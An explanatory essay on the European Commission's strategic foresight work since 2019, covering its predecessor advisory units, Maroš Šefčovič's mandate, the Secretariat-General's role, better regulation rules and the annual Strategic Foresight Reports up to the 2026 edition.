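# Strategic foresight in the European Commission since 2019: its origins, its base in the Secretariat-General and its political leadership

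## Strategic foresight and the Commission's earlier foresight units

Strategic foresight is the structured study of several possible futures, which governments and companies use to inform current decisions. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, President-elect of the European Commission, made foresight part of a Vice-President's portfolio for the first time. Her mission letter assigned it to Maroš Šefčovič of Slovakia, with support from the Secretariat-General, the Commission's central coordinating department. In December 2024 Glenn Micallef of Malta, the Commissioner for Intergenerational Fairness, Youth, Culture and Sport, took over responsibility for foresight.

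The Commission first attempted foresight in the 1970s. From 1989, every President had a small advisory unit that sometimes did foresight. In 2019, a politician became responsible for foresight for the first time.

### Foresight, forecasts and risk assessments

The European Commission's *Strategic foresight* page describes the discipline as exploring different possible futures "in a way that helps to shape a preferable future". So participants are supposed to work out which future they want and what would have to happen first. The Joint Research Centre's *What is strategic foresight?* adds that the work is systematic and collaborative, and both pages state that foresight is not prediction.

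Fabiana Scapolo (2015), in *Foresight and Horizon Scanning*, a set of slides from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), distinguished foresight from forecasting. Forecasting often assumes one probable future, while foresight assumes many futures that people can still bring about or avoid by what they do today. Foresight usually looks 5 to 30 years ahead, further than most planning.

Population ageing shows how forecasting, risk assessment and foresight differ. A forecaster uses birth, death and migration rates to calculate how many people over 65 there will be for each worker in 2050, with a margin of error. A risk assessor starts with something the EU wants to protect, such as the solvency of public pensions, lists the events that could damage it (a long recession, an exodus of young workers) and scores each for likelihood and severity. A foresight team takes ageing largely as given and asks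 what sort of society could result. Most people could work into their seventies, member states could compete for foreign nurses, or whole regions in the south and east could empty out. The team then asks whether a current pension or migration proposal would still make sense in each scenario.

These approaches inform each other. Foresight teams need forecasters' numbers, and one of the JRC's foresight projects, *Risks on the Horizon*, looks for risks that unexpected developments could create. But people confuse them. In slides for a UN meeting in Geneva, the European Commission (2025) listed "Foresight is not forecasting" among the few things its foresight staff had struggled with.

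Commission staff rely on a few standard methods:

- Horizon scanning is an organised search for early signs of change, including odd ones at the edge of current thinking, followed by a judgement about which of them deserve attention.
- Megatrend analysis starts from large forces that are already visible, ageing among them, and works out how they will affect a particular policy.
- Scenarios are accounts of alternative plausible futures, which experts and officials usually build together in workshops. Officials can then stress-test a policy against each one.

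### Who does what in the Commission

The President and all the Commissioners form the College, which takes the Commission's decisions collectively. Each member has a portfolio, the set of subjects for which he or she is politically responsible, and a mission letter in which the President sets out the member's tasks and names the departments that will help. A Commissioner therefore cannot decide anything alone, even within his or her own portfolio. This limit matters a good deal for foresight, which mostly concerns subjects in other Commissioners' portfolios.

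The Commission's permanent departments, most of them called Directorates-General, sit below the College. The Secretariat-General works under the President, supports the College and coordinates the other departments. The JRC, the Commission's science service, dates from 1957 and had just over 3,000 staff at the end of 2014. Scapolo's 2015 chart places it under the Commissioner for education, culture, youth and sport rather than the President. The Secretariat-General now coordinates the Commission's foresight work, and the JRC supplies the know-how and methods.

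### The President's think tank, 1989 to 2019

*Foresight in support of European research and innovation policies*, by three officials of the Commission's research department (Burgelman, Chloupková and Wobbe, 2014), traces the Commission's first foresight to Ralf Dahrendorf. As a Commissioner, Dahrendorf ordered an internal report titled *Europe plus 30*, but he left for the London School of Economics in 1974 without using it. The report still led to FAST, a programme of forecasting and assessment in science and technology that the research department ran from 1979 to 1994. FAST published widely, but its purpose was to advise on research policy.

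Foresight reached the centre of the Commission in 1989, when the Commission under Jacques Delors set up the Forward Studies Unit, better known in Brussels by its French name, the *cellule de prospective*. This small think tank of EU officials reported directly to the President and had the clearest foresight mandate of all the central units before 2019. *Forward Studies Unit launches its own homepage*, a notice from the Commission's research information service, CORDIS, lists its tasks as evaluating European integration, building permanent links with forecasting bodies and working on specific briefs. The list doesn't include the word foresight, but the unit had a long-term remit and used foresight methods. Burgelman and colleagues mention its scenarios for Russia and East Asia.

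The *cellule* was also unusually well placed. According to the Historical Archives of the European Union's *Cabinet Jacques Delors (sous la Commission Delors II)*, Delors's private office dealt with the *cellule* and the Secretariat-General as two separate services, both attached to the President. In *Long-term EU thinking*, a critical history, Giles Merritt, founder of the Brussels think tank Friends of Europe, remembers the *cellule* as a place where Delors encouraged attacks on conventional wisdom.

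The unit survived Delors's departure and Jacques Santer's presidency, but under Romano Prodi it became the Group of Policy Advisers. The Union of International Associations' *European Political Strategy Centre (EPSC)* dates the conversion to May 2000. Burgelman and colleagues describe the new body as a policy advisory group "without foresight activities".

The next version, the Bureau of European Policy Advisers (BEPA), came in 2004, the year José Manuel Barroso took over as Commission President. BEPA's *2013 Annual Activity Report* (2014) lists its core tasks as advice to the President, outreach to civil society, ethics in science, and dialogue with churches and other communities of conviction. Foresight is not among them, but the report also describes a service "focused on forward looking activities", and by 2013 one of BEPA's largest projects was a foresight project.

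That project was the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS). On the European Parliament's initiative, the 2010 EU budget paid for a two-year pilot to see whether the institutions could set up a joint system for identifying long-term trends. A three-year preparatory action followed from 2012, with the Commission, Parliament, the Council and the EU's diplomatic service taking part. BEPA led for the Commission. It managed the budget line, ran the tenders and conferences, and oversaw outside studies on the economy, society and global governance. This work involved the Director-General, the deputy head and seven advisers.

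Parliament wanted an annual report on strategic trends as well as studies. Parltrack's record of the parliamentary file, *Forward policy planning and long-term trends*, shows that members voted for a resolution requesting one on 8 October 2013, by 604 to 59 with 6 abstentions. The report was to reach the institutions before the State of the Union debate and the Commission's yearly work programme. Parliament had therefore asked for an annual foresight document, timed to influence the agenda, seven years before the Commission issued its first Strategic Foresight Report in 2020. BEPA wanted something smaller, a permanent ESPAS with a light structure.

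It is hard to tell whether any of this changed policy, partly because BEPA had no way of measuring its influence. Its main performance indicator was the satisfaction of the President and his cabinet, which they expressed orally in regular meetings. The other indicators were the numbers of events and publications. Merritt thinks BEPA lacked wider impact and suggests, without offering evidence, that this was because Barroso staffed it largely with fellow Portuguese.

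Jean-Claude Juncker replaced BEPA with the European Political Strategy Centre (EPSC) in November 2014. *Communication … European Political Strategy Centre. Mission, Tasks and Organisation Chart* (2014), European Sources Online's record of the founding decision, lists teams for economics, social affairs, sustainable development, foreign affairs, institutions and outreach, but none with foresight in its name. According to EU Monitor's *European Political Strategy Centre (EPSC)*, the centre's remit was tied to Juncker's political priorities, with longer-term advice as an addition.

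In practice, foresight grew at the EPSC. By 2017 the centre had an adviser on strategic foresight, and in 2018, on the Secretariat-General's initiative, it started a foresight newsletter with the JRC. Both facts come from that adviser, who wrote *The new Commission needs better mechanisms to anticipate the crises to come* (2024), a commentary for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. The commentary treats the EPSC as an outlier among units that had mostly served as extensions of the President's cabinet, and says that its closure set back foresight at the top of the Commission. The author was judging his own former workplace, but Merritt, who never worked there, also credits the centre with incisive and forthright analysis, and complains that von der Leyen scrapped it "for reasons never satisfactorily explained".

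In 2019, von der Leyen replaced the European Political Strategy Centre with IDEA (Inspire, Debate, Engage and Accelerate Action). The foresight mandate went instead to Šefčovič, with the Secretariat-General and the JRC to carry it out, and the Commission's own page does not list IDEA among the key foresight actors. According to a European Policy Centre paper, IDEA returned to the older pattern of a unit close to the President's cabinet and largely out of public view.

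Only Santer, among Delors's successors, kept the unit he inherited. Each of the others remade it within about a year of taking office, sometimes dropping foresight and sometimes reviving it. Advisers who serve at the President's pleasure have excellent access for as long as the President is interested. Moving foresight to the Secretariat-General gave up some of that access in exchange for a place in a permanent department.

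### Foresight in the science and research departments

The JRC had meanwhile built up its own foresight practice, with steadier institutional backing. In the mid-1990s it opened the Institute for Prospective Technological Studies in Seville, which followed new developments in science and technology for the Commission and ran foresight projects, including one on "ambient intelligence". Scapolo records that the JRC also did technology foresight for the *cellule de prospective*. The JRC created a dedicated foresight unit in June 2014 and, according to the European Commission's *Competence Centre on Foresight*, launched that centre in June 2018 to bring foresight into EU policymaking generally.

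Before then, according to Scapolo's slides, the JRC carried out six foresight studies in about two years, several of them for a "customer" department. For the department in charge of industry, it studied how standards could help new production systems by 2025. That study took 18 months and involved six workshops and more than 70 experts from universities, industry, standards bodies and government. The research department ordered a study of food and healthy diets up to 2050, and the health department ordered one on food safety. Each of these studies answered one department's question, and no one was responsible for considering the results together or presenting the conclusions to the College.

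The research department opened an in-house foresight unit in the early 2000s and then lost it. Burgelman and colleagues write that foresight "had no place inside the Commission after 2005", but this can only be true of their own department, since foresight work continued in Seville. Interest returned after the 2008 financial crisis. An expert forum met from 2011 to 2014, and its advice led to plans for a foresight "hub" to help set research priorities. In 2013 the Commission's Chief Scientific Adviser and BEPA also set up an internal foresight network.

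By mid-2014, the Commission had a presidential bureau running ESPAS, a scientific adviser's network, a planned hub in the research department and a new unit at the JRC, and three of these four were less than two years old.

### Šefčovič's case for change

On 9 September 2020, the day the Commission published its first Strategic Foresight Report, Šefčovič called the Commission's earlier approach "piecemeal", which is a fair description on this record. He also said, in an interview reported in Research Professional News' *New EU foresight system could have helped with Covid-19, says Commission vice-president*, that the EU would have been better placed to handle Covid-19 if the Commission had adopted the new approach 12 to 18 months sooner.

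He reasoned that scientists had warned of a pandemic, "but the foresight was not strategic". In his view, political leaders never properly discussed this unwelcome warning because they have to concentrate on whatever is most important that day.

The dates make the claim look optimistic. Twelve to eighteen months before September 2020 is March to September 2019, when Juncker was still President and the EPSC still existed. The virus reached Europe in January 2020, four to ten months later, which is less time than the JRC had needed for its study of industrial standards. Even if, as Šefčovič could reply, the warnings already existed and only the discussion was missing, someone would still have had to buy masks and agree on border rules afterwards, and national governments held much of the power to do so. Šefčovič himself took office as Vice-President for foresight in December 2019, some weeks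 before the first European cases, and had hardly begun to build the system he was describing when they appeared.

The larger difficulty is with the diagnosis. If researchers gave warning and leaders did not act on it, the Commission had enough foresight but paid too little attention to it. The former EPSC adviser agrees on the facts. The European Policy Centre commentary describes the pandemic as an expected threat for which the EU "at all levels was wholly unprepared". Neither he nor Šefčovič identifies a particular warning or who failed to take it further, so readers cannot check where the failure occurred.

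One answer to this is that "strategic" foresight includes getting decision-makers' attention, so a study that none of them takes up is unfinished. A Commissioner can read a warning in a scientific report without having to respond, but one who takes part in a scenario exercise has to work out what to do in the first week, and with which stocks. A European Policy Centre paper makes a similar argument, that foresight should involve every level of decision-making and is a wasted opportunity without policy action.

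The commentary rates the brainpower of the JRC's scientists as unparalleled but considers them too far from the Commission's leadership. This seems right as far as it goes, and a Vice-President could repair that weakness. Unlike the scientists, he sits in the College, where he can raise a neglected subject and ask colleagues why nobody has dealt with it. He cannot make them act, because the College decides collectively. Šefčovič acknowledged this limit when he said that if the evidence warned of trouble, it would be up to the Commission's leaders to act on it. He would also face the same crowded days that he blamed for the earlier neglect.

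Ageing is a harder test of foresight than the pandemic, since nobody can claim to have missed it. Merritt points out that Europe will have fewer workers, fewer taxpayers and many more pensioners, with the south and east hit hardest, and that the Commission says too little about the difficult choices this involves. The JRC had published a long analysis of ageing across the EU's regions, which Merritt thought ended lamely by observing that policy can do little to affect demographic trends. A Vice-President could have had that report written more sharply and put on the College's agenda, but the choices would have been just as difficult. The JRC's foresight staff put "Short-term thinking" first on the list of struggles they drew up for the Geneva meeting in April 2025, more than four years after Šefčovič's interview.

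## Šefčovič's foresight mandate and the role of the Secretariat-General

Von der Leyen's *Mission letter* (2019) to Šefčovič, dated 10 September, offered him the post of Vice-President for Interinstitutional Relations and Foresight. The post came without a Directorate-General, since only the three Executive Vice-Presidents, of eight Vice-Presidents in all, would have one under their authority. The Secretariat-General would help Šefčovič, and he would work under von der Leyen's guidance on everything in the letter.

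### The four foresight tasks

In the letter's short section on foresight, von der Leyen first asked Šefčovič to strengthen the Commission's "culture of evidence-based policymaking" and make full use of the research it already had. She thought this would matter most for the digital and climate transitions, and she wanted it to feed into the Conference on the Future of Europe, a planned series of EU debates with citizens. She then set him four tasks.

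The broadest of the four tasks in the letter was to lead the Commission's work on strategic foresight. Šefčovič was to concentrate on long-term trends and find the areas where policy, research and technology were most likely to bring social, economic and environmental progress. This task is narrower than foresight as the Commission now defines it, because it starts from trends and looks for opportunities. The letter does not mention scenarios, and none of the tasks involves looking for risks. The theme of the first annual report, a year later during the pandemic, was resilience.

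Šefčovič was also to coordinate the Commission's work on the European Battery Alliance, through which the Commission, national governments and companies were trying to build a battery industry in Europe. This is industrial policy, which seems out of place among foresight duties. He most likely kept this work from his previous job as Vice-President for the Energy Union. But batteries fit von der Leyen's description of foresight quite well, since the Commission expected the technology to matter and acted on that expectation.

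Šefčovič was to draw on the JRC's work for the yearly foresight report, which was meant to help the Commission set its priorities and show how policies in different areas could serve the same objectives. With electric cars, for example, climate officials want more of them on the road, trade officials want secure supplies of lithium, and environment officials want to keep mines away from protected habitats. Each department can make another's job harder by doing its own well. A report that covers all three subjects can at least help officials notice these conflicts.

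The last task, helping von der Leyen develop the annual work programme, had the most potential influence. The programme lists the main proposals that the Commission plans for the coming year, and each gets staff, a deadline and eventually a place on the College's agenda. Parliament had wanted a similar link in 2013, when it asked for a report on long-term trends in time for the work programme. In September 2020 the Commission said that future foresight reports would inform the President's State of the Union address and the work programmes that followed, according to EUbusiness' *First annual Strategic Foresight Report* (2020), which reprints the Commission's questions and answers. The letter asks Šefčovič only to "support" von der Leyen, who kept the final say.

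### Why better regulation and interinstitutional relations mattered

Better regulation is the Commission's name for its rules and tools for preparing, assessing and reviewing EU law. Interinstitutional relations are its dealings with Parliament, the Council (where national ministers meet) and other bodies. According to a briefing from EPRS, Parliament's research service, First Vice-President Frans Timmermans was responsible for both under Juncker, along with the rule of law and fundamental rights. Von der Leyen gave the rule of law to Vice-President Věra Jourová and grouped foresight with better regulation and interinstitutional relations. Šefčovič had already handled interinstitutional relations as Vice-President from 2010 to 2014.

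The combination gave Šefčovič a way to get foresight into legislation. Von der Leyen expected every proposal to rest on evidence and to go through an impact assessment, which compares the likely effects of different options. The independent Regulatory Scrutiny Board would then review the assessment. Šefčovič coordinated the Commission's work on the rules for this process. If he could get long-term trends written into them, every department would have to consider those trends, and he wouldn't need to persuade each Commissioner separately.

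Šefčovič also led the talks with Parliament and the Council on annual programming and represented the Commission in the General Affairs Council, where ministers deal with subjects that cut across policy areas. These roles mattered for foresight because the Commission only proposes laws, while Parliament and the Council amend and adopt them. They can easily remove a provision whose benefits are twenty years away if nobody has explained its purpose.

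One of Šefčovič's better regulation duties conflicted with his foresight mandate. Von der Leyen told him to develop a "One In, One Out" principle, under which any proposal that put a new burden on people or businesses should remove an equivalent burden in the same policy area. For example, a law that makes builders prepare new houses for hotter summers costs them money immediately but benefits residents for decades. Foresight would tend to favour such a law, but One In, One Out would make it harder to propose. One advantage of giving him both responsibilities was that someone had to deal with this conflict.

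### The hearing of 30 September 2019

Parliament questions each prospective Commissioner before it votes on the new Commission as a whole. Members of the Constitutional Affairs and Legal Affairs committees questioned Šefčovič on 30 September. Judging by *Maroš Šefčovič assures that principle of 'one in, one out'*, a report in the Brussels news bulletin Agence Europe, foresight took up a fairly small part of the hearing, and members asked more about red tape, conflicts of interest and Parliament's wish to initiate legislation.

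Šefčovič promised to apply the One In, One Out rule on red tape in all areas but rejected a "mechanical approach" that would endanger social and environmental standards. Daniel Freund, a German Green, asked him to name one obsolete law that the Commission would repeal. Šefčovič named none but referred to about 100 texts that the Commission was considering.

When another member asked about foresight, Šefčovič said it was "not something abstract" and described it as using scientific data to anticipate what Europe would be in 2030 and adapt as well as possible. Taken literally, this is closer to forecasting than to foresight, because it assumes a single future that can be predicted with good data. His example was the Battery Alliance, which he said had already enabled Europe to catch up with Asia in the market for electric mobility. This overstated Europe's progress, since Asian companies still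 made most of the world's battery cells in 2019.

The news site European Interest reports that he also wanted the partnership between Parliament and the Commission to become "world-class anticipatory governance". Neither outlet reports that he explained how to tell when this had been achieved.

Some of his promises were easier to check:

- He said that a European network would bring together the national institutions responsible for foresight. The Commission later set one up, although with a different membership from the one it first planned.
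- He proposed turning the REFIT Platform, a group that advised the Commission on simplifying existing laws, into a "fit-for-the-future" platform. A Fit for Future Platform operated from 2021 to 2024.
- He announced a register for 2020 that would show the data and studies behind experts' discussions. Renew Europe (2019), the liberal group in Parliament, welcomed what may have been the same promise in broader terms, as a commitment to publish all expert evidence and impact assessments in a "Common evidence register".

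A complete register of evidence would have helped in judging foresight, because anyone could have looked up a proposal and seen whether it drew on any scenarios.

### Who answered for foresight and who did the work

Šefčovič answered to Parliament for foresight, but he did not run the departments whose officials did the work. The Secretariat-General supported him while working for von der Leyen. According to the European Commission's *Secretariat-General* page, the department must keep the Commission's initiatives in line with the President's political guidelines.

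According to the Commission's 2020 questions and answers, reprinted by EUbusiness, the Secretariat-General and the JRC are jointly responsible for carrying out the mandate. For the annual report, the Secretariat-General coordinates the policy document, and the JRC's foresight centre plays a central part in the exercises behind it, according to the Commission's *Strategic Foresight Reports* page. The JRC also publishes separate research reports on those exercises.

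In practice the JRC may have done more of the work than this suggests. The European Policy Centre commentary describes the JRC as Šefčovič's main support in preparing the yearly report, and mentions his private office and a "Secretariat-General foresight unit" in brackets. The European Commission's foresight page lists the contact address SG-FORESIGHT, which also suggests a dedicated team. Neither source gives the unit's official name or its place on the organisation chart, in 2019 or now, so it is hard to tell how senior the officials in charge of foresight are.

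The administrative side of foresight depended little on the political side, as the changes of September 2023 showed. After Timmermans left to lead a campaign in the Dutch elections, von der Leyen made Šefčovič Executive Vice-President for the European Green Deal, the EU's programme for becoming climate-neutral by 2050. Von der Leyen's *Lettre de mission* (2023), dated 1 September, gave him many new duties, from preparing a climate target for 2040 to cutting the carbon footprint of heavy lorries. He kept foresight, with the same four tasks in almost the same words. The Secretariat-General would continue to support him on foresight and would now also support him on the Green Deal. The Directorate-General for Climate Action would help him only with climate work.

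This continuity seems to have involved little thought, as whoever drafted the 2023 letter had apparently copied parts of it from the old one. The letter still asked Šefčovič to play an active role in the Conference on the Future of Europe, which had ended in May 2022, and to chair the REFIT Platform, although the Fit for Future Platform had been running since 2021.

Parliament's interest had also shifted to other subjects. The environment, industry, transport and agriculture committees questioned Šefčovič on 3 October (European Parliament, 2023), but the Constitutional Affairs Committee, which had been responsible for his 2019 hearing, did not. Foresight was now a small part of his very large job, and probably the easiest part to postpone.

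### What the Secretariat-General offers foresight, and what it may cost

The main argument for putting foresight in the Secretariat-General is its reach across departments. The fisheries department can order a study of fishing in 2050, but it has no standing to tell the energy department that offshore wind farms will take up the same water. The Secretariat-General coordinates both. It also works directly for the President, so it can take good ideas straight to the person who sets the College's agenda.

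Basing foresight in the Secretariat-General risks making it less independent. If a foresight exercise found that one of the President's headline targets would fail in most plausible futures, officials in the department that keeps the Commission in line with the President's guidelines would have to report it. The College also has to adopt the annual report, which is a Commission communication. Officials could play down the finding without suppressing it, for example by calling it a "challenge" and placing it deep in the report. The JRC's separate research reports offer some protection against this, although fewer Commissioners are likely to read them.

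The European Policy Centre commentary raises a related concern that foresight inside a large institution can turn into a checklist, one more round of consultation between departments. It calls for room for "disruption, dissent and experimentation" but would keep foresight in the Secretariat-General. It proposes a new directorate attached permanently to both the Secretariat-General and the President's private office. An outsider with the rank of Deputy Secretary-General would head the directorate and attend College meetings, because an ordinary director-general would struggle to push other directors-general.

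The point about rank is persuasive. The proposal does less for independence, since an outsider who relies on the President for access also has reasons to be agreeable. The commentary itself lists capture, groupthink and "too many bosses" as possible problems for such a directorate. On balance, the Secretariat-General still looks like the right place for foresight, mainly because the earlier think tanks were close to the President but their existence was not secure. But placing foresight there makes the JRC's freedom to publish more important.

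### The project group and the two networks

The Commission set up several bodies to connect foresight with the rest of its work. Šefčovič chaired one of them, the Commissioners' Project Group on Better Regulation and Foresight, which according to EUbusiness gave political direction to the foresight mandate. Commissioners in such a group can settle a disagreement before it reaches the College, but they can't make decisions for the College.

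The Strategic Foresight Network links officials from all the Directorates-General and coordinates long-term policy. It should help them notice conflicting assumptions, for example if transport planners assume cheap electricity in 2040 and energy planners assume shortages. In 2020 the Commission also planned a set of reference scenarios so that departments would test their proposals against the same futures.

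The EU-wide Foresight Network grew out of the promise Šefčovič made at his hearing. According to the European Commission's foresight page, it has two levels. Each member state names a Minister for the Future, and these ministers meet informally at least once a year. Senior national officials meet at least twice a year to prepare the ministers' meetings and follow up on their conclusions. They also cooperate in working groups on particular themes.

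In September 2020 the Commission wanted the network to include think tanks, universities, industry and civil society as well as governments, but the network it now describes consists of national governments and the Commission. Without lobbyists in the room, ministers can probably talk more freely about a possible war or debt crisis. However, most of the participants also have an interest in defending current policy. The ministers' meetings are informal, so their conclusions matter only if the ministers act on them at home. The European Policy Centre commentary counts both networks among the achievements of Šefčovič's term and says that the EU-wide one has encouraged member states to use foresight.

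### Foresight in the better regulation rules

The Better Regulation Toolbox is the Commission's practical guidance for officials who prepare, assess or review laws. In 2020, EUbusiness reports, the Commission said that major initiatives should include foresight in their evidence and that it would make foresight an integral part of the toolbox, including for impact assessments. It also wanted foresight to help judge whether existing laws were still fit for the future. The Commission followed this up with its 2021 better regulation communication, which Verfassungsblog (2026), a constitutional law blog, describes as an attempt to build foresight, sustainability and the green and digital transitions into its policymaking.

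Officials can use foresight when defining a problem, comparing options or evaluating an existing law. For example, a hypothetical law on how much river water power stations may use for cooling could set either a fixed limit or one that falls when rivers run low. With today's rainfall the two might perform equally well, and the fixed limit would be simpler. Testing both against a scenario of long summer droughts in the 2040s could show that the fixed limit would leave a river nearly dry. The Commission calls this kind of test "wind-tunnelling".

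It is much harder to find a real example of foresight influencing an impact assessment. The European Commission's foresight page lists several projects that departments have run on their own subjects, often with the JRC. They include a system for detecting emerging environmental issues, a study of the role of fishers up to 2050, and an exercise on the risks and opportunities of new technologies for internal security. The page lists no impact assessment that used foresight, let alone one in which foresight changed the preferred option. This is a serious omission, because an effect on policy would be easiest to see in an impact assessment.

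Foresight is much less visible in the Commission's 2026 revision of its approach to better regulation. The main text of the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), dated 28 April, does not mention it. The nearest it comes is a sentence saying that rules should "embed anticipatory and long-term considerations". The Commission's main concerns are now simpler laws, lower costs and stricter enforcement. It deals with an uncertain future mostly by planning to revisit laws later, through regular evaluations and "sunset clauses", which make a law lapse on a fixed date. These are sensible precautions, but they work only after a law is in force, so they do not help officials choose between options when drafting it.

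Some other changes could leave less room for foresight. Impact assessments are to concentrate on each proposal's key impacts, with figures and statistics "playing a prominent role". Scenarios rarely produce a single figure, so officials short of time may leave them out. In the most urgent cases, the Commission can skip the usual procedure and publish a shorter analysis up to three months after the proposal. This analysis must cover the problem, the chosen approach and the key impacts, including costs, benefits and consistency with climate goals, but scenarios and long-term trends are not required. The Commission can treat a proposal as urgent because it anticipates a crisis, so an early warning could lead to a shorter analysis.

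None of this removes foresight from the rules. The Commission left the detail to a revision of its guidelines and toolbox, and its foresight page still refers officials to the toolbox for advice. But the new approach took effect immediately, before that revision. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November, says new initiatives will be based on the "revamped" framework. Whether officials still have to consider foresight when they prepare a law will depend on the revised toolbox.

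## The annual Strategic Foresight Reports

A Strategic Foresight Report is a Commission communication, which the College adopts and addresses to Parliament and the Council. It is not legally binding. The 2025 edition runs to 16 pages and lists dozens of things the EU "should" do, but no department has to draft a proposal as a result. The reports can affect policy only indirectly, by changing what goes into the President's speeches, the work programme or later legislation.

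### How the Commission makes a report

In the first report, the European Commission promised to base later editions on full "foresight cycles", each lasting up to a year. Officials and outside experts would start by working out how the EU had reached its present position and where current trends would take it if nobody acted. They would then develop alternative futures, agree on what they wanted and draw up several roadmaps, with timetables, for achieving it. Finally, they would choose a roadmap and a set of indicators so that the EU could tell later if it had gone off course.

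The Commission starts each report by choosing a theme. In the 2020 report, it narrowed the choice for 2021 to three subjects: "open strategic autonomy" (the EU's ability to act alone when it must while staying open to trade), jobs and skills for the green transition, and the links between the green and digital transitions. It then discussed the theme at the ESPAS conference in November 2020, according to its page on the first edition. Open strategic autonomy became the theme in 2021, and the green and digital transitions followed in 2022.

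The reports draw on the JRC's research and on horizon scanning by ESPAS. For the 2021 edition, the JRC produced a separate study, *Shaping and securing the EU's open strategic autonomy by 2040 and beyond*.

The Commission also consults widely. For the 2025 edition, it issued a public call for evidence and heard from its own departments, the other EU institutions, EU agencies, think tanks and national governments. The Commission lists these consultations in a footnote to its *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* (2025), but does not explain there what it changed as a result.

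After the College adopts the report, the Commission is supposed to use it for the State of the Union address, the work programme and longer-term planning. In 2020 and 2021, however, the College adopted the report only a week before von der Leyen gave the address, and in 2025 only the day before. Her staff can presumably see drafts, but in those years Parliament and the public had almost no time to discuss the report before she announced her plans. The 2022 and 2023 editions came out about ten weeks ahead, much closer to what Parliament wanted in 2013.

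### The editions so far

| Edition | Date | Theme | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9 September 2020 | Resilience in four dimensions | Prototype dashboards for measuring resilience |
| 2021 | 8 September 2021 | The EU's capacity and freedom to act | Ten strategic areas for open strategic autonomy |
| 2022 | 29 June 2022 | The green and digital transitions | Ten areas for action |
| 2023 | 6 July 2023 | Sustainability and wellbeing | Ten areas for action |
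| 2025 | 9 September 2025 | "Resilience 2.0" | A vision for 2040 and eight areas for action |

The middle three editions share a format. According to Santander's *Strategic Foresight Report*, the Spanish bank's summary of the 2021 edition, the Commission started with a few large trends, such as climate change, new technology, pressure on democracy and shifts in the global order and population. It then identified ten areas in which the EU could strengthen its position by 2050. The list does not show which area should be funded first.

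The Commission lists no edition for 2024. In the 2025 report, it dates its earlier reports "2020-2023" and does not explain the gap, although it still calls the series annual. In 2024, the EU institutions published a joint report on long-term trends, *Choosing Europe's future*, through ESPAS, and the Commission took some of the population figures in its 2025 report from it.

### Resilience in 2020

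The Commission adopted the first report six months into the pandemic. The report defined resilience as the ability to withstand challenges and also to go through major changes "in a sustainable, fair, and democratic manner". By this definition, a hospital that ran out of masks in March 2020 and later went back to the same single supplier would have recovered without becoming more resilient.

The Commission considered whether Covid-19 had sped up or slowed down each of 14 megatrends that the JRC monitors. It then looked for weaknesses and strengths in four dimensions: social and economic, geopolitical, green, and digital. It found that the pandemic had deepened inequality and accelerated automation, and that the EU relied too heavily on other countries for critical raw materials, the minerals used in batteries, wind turbines and electronics. The strengths included Europe's diversified trade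 and the manufacturers that had switched quickly to making masks and ventilators.

Much of this was useful hindsight. The Commission left most of the foresight, including the scenarios, for later. Its main new tool was a set of prototype "resilience dashboards", collections of indicators for the EU and each member state. They were meant to help assess whether the Commission's policies were "effectively making the EU more resilient".

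When the Commission returned to resilience in its 2025 report, it wrote that the EU had "already demonstrated resilience" and gave examples, such as the joint purchase of vaccines and the search for new gas suppliers after Russia cut deliveries. These are real achievements, but examples chosen by the Commission cannot show whether the EU as a whole had become more resilient since 2020. The dashboards might have shown this, but the Commission did not use them for that purpose.

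### "Resilience 2.0" and the transitional report of 2025

The Commission uses "Resilience 2.0" to mean preparing for several possible futures in advance instead of responding to each crisis as it comes. It had already expressed a similar idea in 2020, when it wrote that the EU should "bounce forward" and not just recover. The larger change is that it now gives more weight to security, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Commission links the report to its preparedness strategy, which followed a review by Sauli Niinistö, the former President of Finland.

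The Commission wants the EU in 2040 to be secure, democratic and prosperous, with a healthy environment. It proposes action in eight areas: the EU's role in the world, security, technology and research, the economy and jobs, wellbeing, education, democracy, and demographic change.

The Commission described the report as transitional when presenting it in Strasbourg, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission aims to be proactive and anticipate crises* (2025). It was the first edition of von der Leyen's second term, and the Commission said that "the full range of foresight methods and tools" would support the reports only from 2026. The 2025 report relied heavily on existing Commission strategies and on the reports by Niinistö and two former Italian prime ministers, Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, and included no set of alternative futures.

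"Transitional" is an odd description for the fifth report in a series, particularly as the Commission had promised in 2020 to run full foresight cycles. The Commission may have chosen it because the new College had been in office for only nine months, and a full cycle can take a year.

The most exploratory parts of the report are four short boxes based on ESPAS's horizon scanning. In one, governments and companies form alliances to control a raw material, much as OPEC has tried to control oil. Another covers solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. Several countries could test it, although no international rules govern it. The third box covers life deep underground and in the ocean, and the fourth covers the political use of data from people's nervous systems. The recommendations briefly mention geoengineering and ocean exploration again, but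 not data from nervous systems.

The report's treatment of ageing shows what it loses by not using scenarios. The Commission expects the EU to have 17 million fewer people of working age in 2040 than in 2023. Its analysis mentions legal migration as one possible remedy and acknowledges that the subject is politically sensitive, but the Commission leaves migration out of its recommendations on demographic change. There it proposes a framework on intergenerational fairness, which was by then part of Glenn Micallef's job, and treats ageing as "an opportunity rather than a destabilising force". If the Commission had compared a future in which Europe admits many more foreign workers with one in which it admits hardly any, it would have had to discuss who would staff care homes in the second.

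The Commission warns that artificial intelligence could give many more people capabilities that only governments or experts once had, including help with advanced bioweapons and cyberattacks. It wants the EU to make sure the most advanced AI "can be safely developed in Europe", to assess the risks of misuse, malfunction and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend), and to prepare for upheaval in the labour market. It also lists superintelligence among the controversial technologies that call for a precautionary approach.

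### The 2026 report

The call for evidence for the next report, on how the EU can shape its long-term role in the world, ran from 11 December 2025 to 22 January 2026. Europalov's *Strategisk fremsynsrapport 2026 for EUs politikkutvikling*, a page on a Norwegian site that follows EU law, still listed the report as in preparation in February 2026. Searches up to early December found no adopted text, so it is unclear whether the College has adopted one. If it has not, the report is too late for the 2027 work programme.

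The preparations do seem to have involved real scenario work. Michael Strange, who teaches international relations in Sweden, took part in roundtables in Brussels with other academics, artists, consultants and people from civil society. In Malmö University's *The future of the EU, our species, and an AI overload*, Strange recalls that one table explored a future in which cities, regions and local groups become much stronger. Others expected sharper rivalry between the United States and China, or "some kind of AI overlord". Participants were not supposed to recommend policies. The futures they discussed differ from one another far more than anything in the 2025 report.

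Strange's table, however, chose its scenario partly because its members liked it. They saw local groups as the EU's greatest potential strength and thought most governments had cut their funding. Such a scenario is useful for working out a preferred future but less useful for identifying what could go wrong with current policy.

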